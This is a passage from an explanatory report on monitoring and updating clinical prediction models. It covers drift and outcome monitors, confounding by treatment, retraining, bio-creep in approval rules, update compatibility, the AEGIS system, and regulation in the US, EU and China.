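Feng, Gossmann and colleagues accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. Their alarm limit also changed over time. They repeatedly simulated outcomes for the same patients, assuming no change in risk, and set the limit so that only the chosen share of simulations crossed it.

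The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the chart had started to climb in May, so the alarm came about half a year after the apparent change. With a 20% false alarm rate, the alarm alone is moderate evidence of a real change. A second, Bayesian method also raised an alarm at about the same time, but it used the same patients, so the two alarms are not independent.

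The alarm also didn't show the cause. The researchers suggest three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. A hospital that used the calculator would have needed staff to find out which of these mattered before deciding what to do.

### What inputs alone can reveal

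Nausea after surgery appears quickly, but other outcomes take years. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of a blood test for early cancer, which its developer evaluates by checking whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. Until the outcomes arrive, a hospital can monitor only the model's inputs and scores. These can reveal a broken data feed, a laboratory that has changed its units or a new type of patient, but not whether the model is still right, as the example of the swapped cat and dog labels showed.

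Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (*AEGIS*, 2026) measured how well an input monitor distinguishes patients from two hospitals in a public intensive care dataset. The monitor compares 34 features of a batch of patients, one at a time, with those of the first hospital. Its drift score is the share of features that differ significantly, and it flags the batch if the score reaches 0.30.

| Patients in each batch | AUC | Average drift score at the second hospital | Batches from the second hospital flagged |
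|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

The monitor flagged no batches from the first hospital. With 100 patients, the scores separated the two hospitals perfectly, yet none reached the threshold.

The difference between the hospitals is the same in every row, but the drift score rises from 0.04 to 0.54 because smaller differences become statistically significant in larger samples. With the same threshold, the monitor is therefore less sensitive at a small hospital than at a large one. With enough patients, even differences too small to matter would raise the score. These results also do not show whether a sepsis model would be less accurate at the second hospital.

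### When treatment hides the outcome

Outcomes can also mislead a monitor. Suppose a calculator correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication. Their doctors then provide care that halves the risk, so 20 patients have the complication instead of 40. Chance typically moves such a count by about five, so a CUSUM chart would raise an alarm even though the model was right. Retraining on these patients would make the model predict 20%, as in the self-defeating dropout warnings, and doctors might then stop giving the care that helped.

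One remedy is to monitor only patients who received ordinary care, since the prediction didn't alter their outcomes. But if doctors follow the model, most of these patients have low predicted risks. An overall measure such as accuracy or AUC would mainly describe the easy cases, and it would change whenever doctors changed whom they treated.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues compare patients with the same predicted risk. They prove that an ordinary monitor can use untreated patients alone if either of two conditions holds.

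The first is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those who got extra treatment must be people who would have been as likely to have the complication without it as those who didn't get it. This is true if doctors decide who gets it by the score alone. If they also consider age, for instance, the monitor can compare patients with the same score and age.

Under the second condition, time-constant selection bias, doctors can use information that isn't in the records. Suppose patients with a score of 40% have a 40% risk without treatment, but doctors recognise and treat the sicker ones, so the untreated patients have a risk of 30%. If the risk without treatment later rises to 50% for the whole group and 40% for the untreated patients, the monitor measures the correct rise of 10 percentage points, although its estimate of the risk is too low both times. This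 works only while the difference in risk between the whole group and the untreated patients stays the same.

The gap may change if doctors notice that a model has become less reliable and start to trust their own judgement more. The 2022 version simulates the worst case, in which doctors change their behaviour at the moment the model fails. In that simulation, the monitor's chance of detecting the failure falls by 30%. The researchers consider such exact timing unlikely.

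The nausea study assumed that the first condition held. It counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs, so the "untreated" group included people who received one. If the department began giving one drug to patients who would previously have had none, nausea in that group would fall even if the patients were otherwise the same. The alarm may therefore partly reflect a change in care.

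Doctors' trust in a model can also make its failures harder to detect. If they treat nearly everyone with a high score, few high-risk patients are left untreated for monitoring. In simulations where the largest change affected those patients, high trust delayed the alarm considerably. Another method, which gives more weight to the few untreated high-risk patients, did not detect the change. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, trust made little difference. One solution is to withhold the prediction from doctors for a random sample of patients, where this is ethical, much as a bank approves some payments regardless of their score.

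### Retraining while the monitor runs

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues also tested a version of the nausea calculator that learned continuously. They retrained it every ten patients, using 40% of the patients for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Separating the two groups avoids using the same outcome to both retrain and test the model, but it leaves less data for each task.

The monitor raised no alarm about the retrained calculator, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. These results support retraining less than they seem to, because the monitoring began in October 2020, about five months after the apparent change, so the retrained calculator was never given the test that the frozen one failed. An AUC of 0.59 is also poor, so the calculator may be of little help in deciding who needs a drug even if it is well calibrated.

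In simulations, retraining interfered with monitoring. After a small change, retraining often restored the model's calibration before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm, and fewer than half of the runs ended in one. After a large change, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients, even though the model was still giving wrong risks. A hospital that retrains often should therefore not assume that predictions are accurate because the monitor has raised no alarm.

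### Approving changes in advance

Regulators designed their rules for products that stay the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission for later changes. A manufacturer that wants to retrain a model every quarter could face four more reviews a year.

A predetermined change control plan avoids this by getting the changes approved together with the device. Its legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added on 29 December 2022, as FDA (2024) explains in a draft guidance for all medical devices. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, describes the three parts of a plan. The last column shows what they might contain for the nausea calculator:

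| Part | What it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change the manufacturer plans | Refit the model on new patients, keeping the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, and the performance a new version must reach | Retrain every quarter, test on 1,000 later patients and require an AUC of at least 0.70 |
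| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol limits the risks | A new drug policy could distort the outcomes, so the manufacturer checks treatment records first |

If a new version fits the description and passes the protocol, the manufacturer records the change and releases it without another FDA review. If a retrained calculator reaches an AUC of only 0.68, or the developers want to add a genetic test as an input, the plan does not cover the change and the ordinary rules apply, which usually means a new submission. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* lists possible triggers for retraining, including a set amount of new data, detected drift, a fall in performance and a fixed schedule.

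The FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, replacing a December 2024 edition. It covers the three main routes by which devices reach the US market. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can choose not to have a plan.

Most AI-enabled devices are cleared without a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues, whose research covered 2023 to 2025, called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. IntuitionLabs, a software company, puts the share of new AI device clearances with a plan at 10.2% by 2025, but it took the number from another company. Neither source shows how many manufacturers wanted to update their models, and a manufacturer that never intends to retrain has no use for a plan.

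### How small losses add up

A plan for updating a model needs a rule for comparing each new version with the old one, and a rule that seems reasonable can still let performance decline over many updates. Suppose a manufacturer may release any version whose AUC is at most 0.01 lower than the previous version's. Ten updates could lower the AUC from 0.80 to 0.70 without breaking the rule. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from trials that test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin.

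Manufacturers have reason to ask for a margin, because no test on a limited number of patients can prove that two versions are equally good, and because a slightly less accurate version may be cheaper or need fewer measurements.

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a rule that looks stricter. A new version may lose up to 0.05 in sensitivity or specificity, but it must improve on at least one of them. The simulated manufacturer submits versions that lose 0.025 on one measure and gain 0.0125 on the other, alternating between the two. If both measures start at 0.80, this happens:

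| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| First update | 0.775 | 0.8125 |
| Second update | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| Tenth update | 0.7375 | 0.7375 |

Each version meets the rule when compared with the one before it, so all of them would pass even a perfect test. But the tenth version is worse than the original by more than the permitted margin on both measures.

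Comparing each version only with the original would stop this decline at the second update. But if the first 15 updates improve the model a lot, a later version can lose all of that improvement and still match the original. In simulations where models improved and then alternately declined and recovered, this policy did about as badly as approving every update.

The researchers instead require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version already approved. They also limit the number of mistakes over time. If a manufacturer submits 15 harmful updates and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

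1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%

assuming the tests are independent. One of their policies gives all the tests in a period a shared error budget. With a budget of 0.2 and 15 equal tests, each harmful update could have only about a 1.3% chance of passing.

Stricter tests also delay good updates. In the simulation with alternating improvement and decline, simply comparing each update with the latest version produced the highest average performance, even though this test had allowed steady decline in the other simulation. The error guarantees also assume that the patient population stays the same. Feng points out in the 2020 paper on updates that they can fail when the data shift, which is when a manufacturer has most reason to retrain.

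The FDA's rules prevent one form of bio-creep. Many new devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the new one must be equivalent to the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. A company therefore can't use a rival's worse update as its standard. The rival's own updates could still get gradually worse, depending on the comparison its protocol requires.

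### New errors in a more accurate version

An update can raise a model's accuracy and still make its users' decisions worse, because users learn where the model tends to fail and an update can move the failures elsewhere. Gagan Bansal and colleagues described this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019).

Suppose a model judges 100 patients and gets ten wrong, all of them elderly. The doctor has learned to check its advice for elderly patients and corrects every error, so all 100 decisions are right. An update then cuts the errors to five, but all five are in younger patients, whose results the doctor no longer checks. The model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the accuracy of the doctor's final decisions falls from 100% to 95%.

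Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the old version was right about 90 patients and the new one is wrong about five of them, so the compatibility score is 85 / 90, or 94%. In tests on three tasks (predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk), ordinary retraining didn't produce compatible updates. In experiments with people, updates that made the model more accurate could make the person and model perform worse together.

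Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ discourages new errors but may leave more of the old ones uncorrected. The best value depends on how people use the model. If software acts on the predictions and nobody checks them, an update can't disrupt users' habits, so accuracy and the harm errors cause matter more.

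Later work found the problem in other settings. Megha Srivastava and colleagues (2020) showed that training on large, noisy datasets can reduce compatibility even when accuracy improves. In 2021, Sijie Yan and colleagues studied image classifiers and called the new errors "negative flips". Combining several networks reduced these errors but required more computing.

A hospital can measure compatibility before an update by running both versions on the same patients and listing those that only the new one gets wrong. If those patients have something in common, the hospital can warn staff. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the FDA's guidance also covers labelling, which could inform users that a device will change. The doctor in the example would not know from a general notice to start checking younger patients.

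### AEGIS, a system for deciding on updates

Regulators describe what manufacturers should control but let them set the numerical limits. AEGIS, developed mainly at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm and published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, turns such requirements into rules that software can apply. One part sorts new patients' data into datasets, another measures performance and drift, and a third selects the action to take.

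After each retraining, AEGIS approves the new version, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it to human review, or rejects it. It separately uses data from the newest patients to check the version already in use, and can raise an alarm about it. A new version can therefore be ready for release while the old one is failing. In the worst case, AEGIS rejects the new version and raises an alarm about the old one, so the hospital has no safe model.

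The alarm addresses a gap in the FDA's adverse event reporting. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events reported to the agency for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The reporting system records individual incidents, so a gradual loss of accuracy may never appear in it.

They tested AEGIS on a sepsis model, using a fixed set of 4,067 patients to judge every version. The original sensitivity was 72.3%. AEGIS was to reject any version below 65%, and to send one to human review if it was below 66% or more than 1.5 percentage points below the original. These are some of the results:

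| Update | New training data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.922 | Approve with extra monitoring |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary patients | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.922 | Human review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted measurements | 69.7% | 95.6% | 0.920 | Approve, with an alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 ordinary patients | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.919 | Approve |
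| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted data | 42.8% | 99.9% | 0.912 | Reject, with an alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues designed the last five updates to trigger particular decisions, so the table shows whether the rules work as intended, not whether AEGIS would detect problems in a hospital.

AEGIS's approval of update 8 doesn't fit the stated rules. The update's sensitivity was 2.6 points below the original's and lower than that of update 7, which went to human review. The paper mentions a "deferral" in the full system that changes this decision, but the rules in its main text don't include one. This is a serious weakness because the system is meant to make decisions easy to audit.

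The AUC hardly changed, even after the corrupted data, so the model still ranked patients almost as well as before. Most changes in sensitivity came with an opposite change in specificity, which suggests that retraining mainly shifted the point at which the model flags a patient. A new threshold might have repaired much of the damage in update 10 and undone the small drop that triggered a review of update 7.

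That drop may also have been chance. If 8.8% of the test patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, there were about 357 cases, and a fall of 2.1 points is only seven or eight of them. When Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test patients, they got the same decision only 59% of the time. They recommend formal confidence intervals when a hospital has fewer than about 500 patients, but the small number of sepsis cases makes intervals useful here too.

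AEGIS also kept every new batch for training, even when it rejected the model. After update 10, the corrupted patient records made up more than half of the training data. The experiment ended there, but the next version would have been trained on them too. A hospital would need to reject the model and also remove the corrupted batch from the training data.

The second test used software that outlines brain tumours on scans. The Dice score measured how closely its outlines matched an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. The fixed test set contained 200 patients scanned after treatment. AEGIS released a version only if it beat the last approved one. The seventh update scored 0.742, and AEGIS rejected the next five, which scored from 0.698 to 0.723.

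These rejections may have been too strict. By then, most of the new training scans came from patients who had not yet had surgery. The model's score on incoming batches of these patients rose from 0.84 to 0.93, while its score on the earlier type of patient fell. The batches differed, so the comparison is rough, but a fixed test set, like a frozen model, can become outdated.

Afdideh and colleagues also tried a more lenient rule that allowed each version to score up to about 0.019 below the last approved one. AEGIS then approved all five versions, because each approval lowered the standard for the next. The score fell from 0.742 to 0.698, more than twice the loss permitted for any one version, which is an example of bio-creep in real scans. A system needs some tolerance for chance variation, but also a limit on the total loss since the best approved version.

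The researchers stress that AEGIS has not been evaluated clinically and that its thresholds are illustrative. Its drift score measures changes only in the inputs. They suggest that future versions could compare a new model's predictions with those of older ones to detect tampered data. The same comparison could reveal the new errors that Bansal and colleagues warned about, which averages such as sensitivity can hide.

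### Rules in Europe, China and US banking

Unlike the FDA's guidance, the EU AI Act is binding law. It requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a product meets the legal requirements, after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

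The Act also requires providers whose systems keep learning after sale to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operation. This problem arises when a welfare office retrains its model on people the model selected. Providers must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and access to public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

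Medical devices must also satisfy the EU's separate device law. Afdideh and colleagues say this law has no equivalent of the FDA's change plan. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* says that any significant change to an algorithm requires a new conformity assessment under the device law, and that this may lead manufacturers to freeze their models. A change that is exempt under the AI Act could therefore still need approval as a change to the device.

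China is stricter about continuous learning. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's regulator requires medical algorithms to stay locked in use. A new type of algorithm normally needs a new submission. Retraining on new data needs one only if there is a statistically significant difference in performance from the last registered version. Comparing against the registered version limits bio-creep. But statistical significance depends on the number of test patients, so a manufacturer with a small test set could miss a real decline, while one with a large test set might have to make a submission for a tiny improvement.

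US banks have more freedom. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk is only advisory and has no counterpart to FDA clearance. Banks generally approve their own fraud and credit models, and supervisors may examine them later. A bank can therefore recalibrate its default forecasts as soon as its own reviewers agree, which is useful because the economy can change within months. However, an outside examiner may not see a bad update until the bank has used it on thousands of customers.
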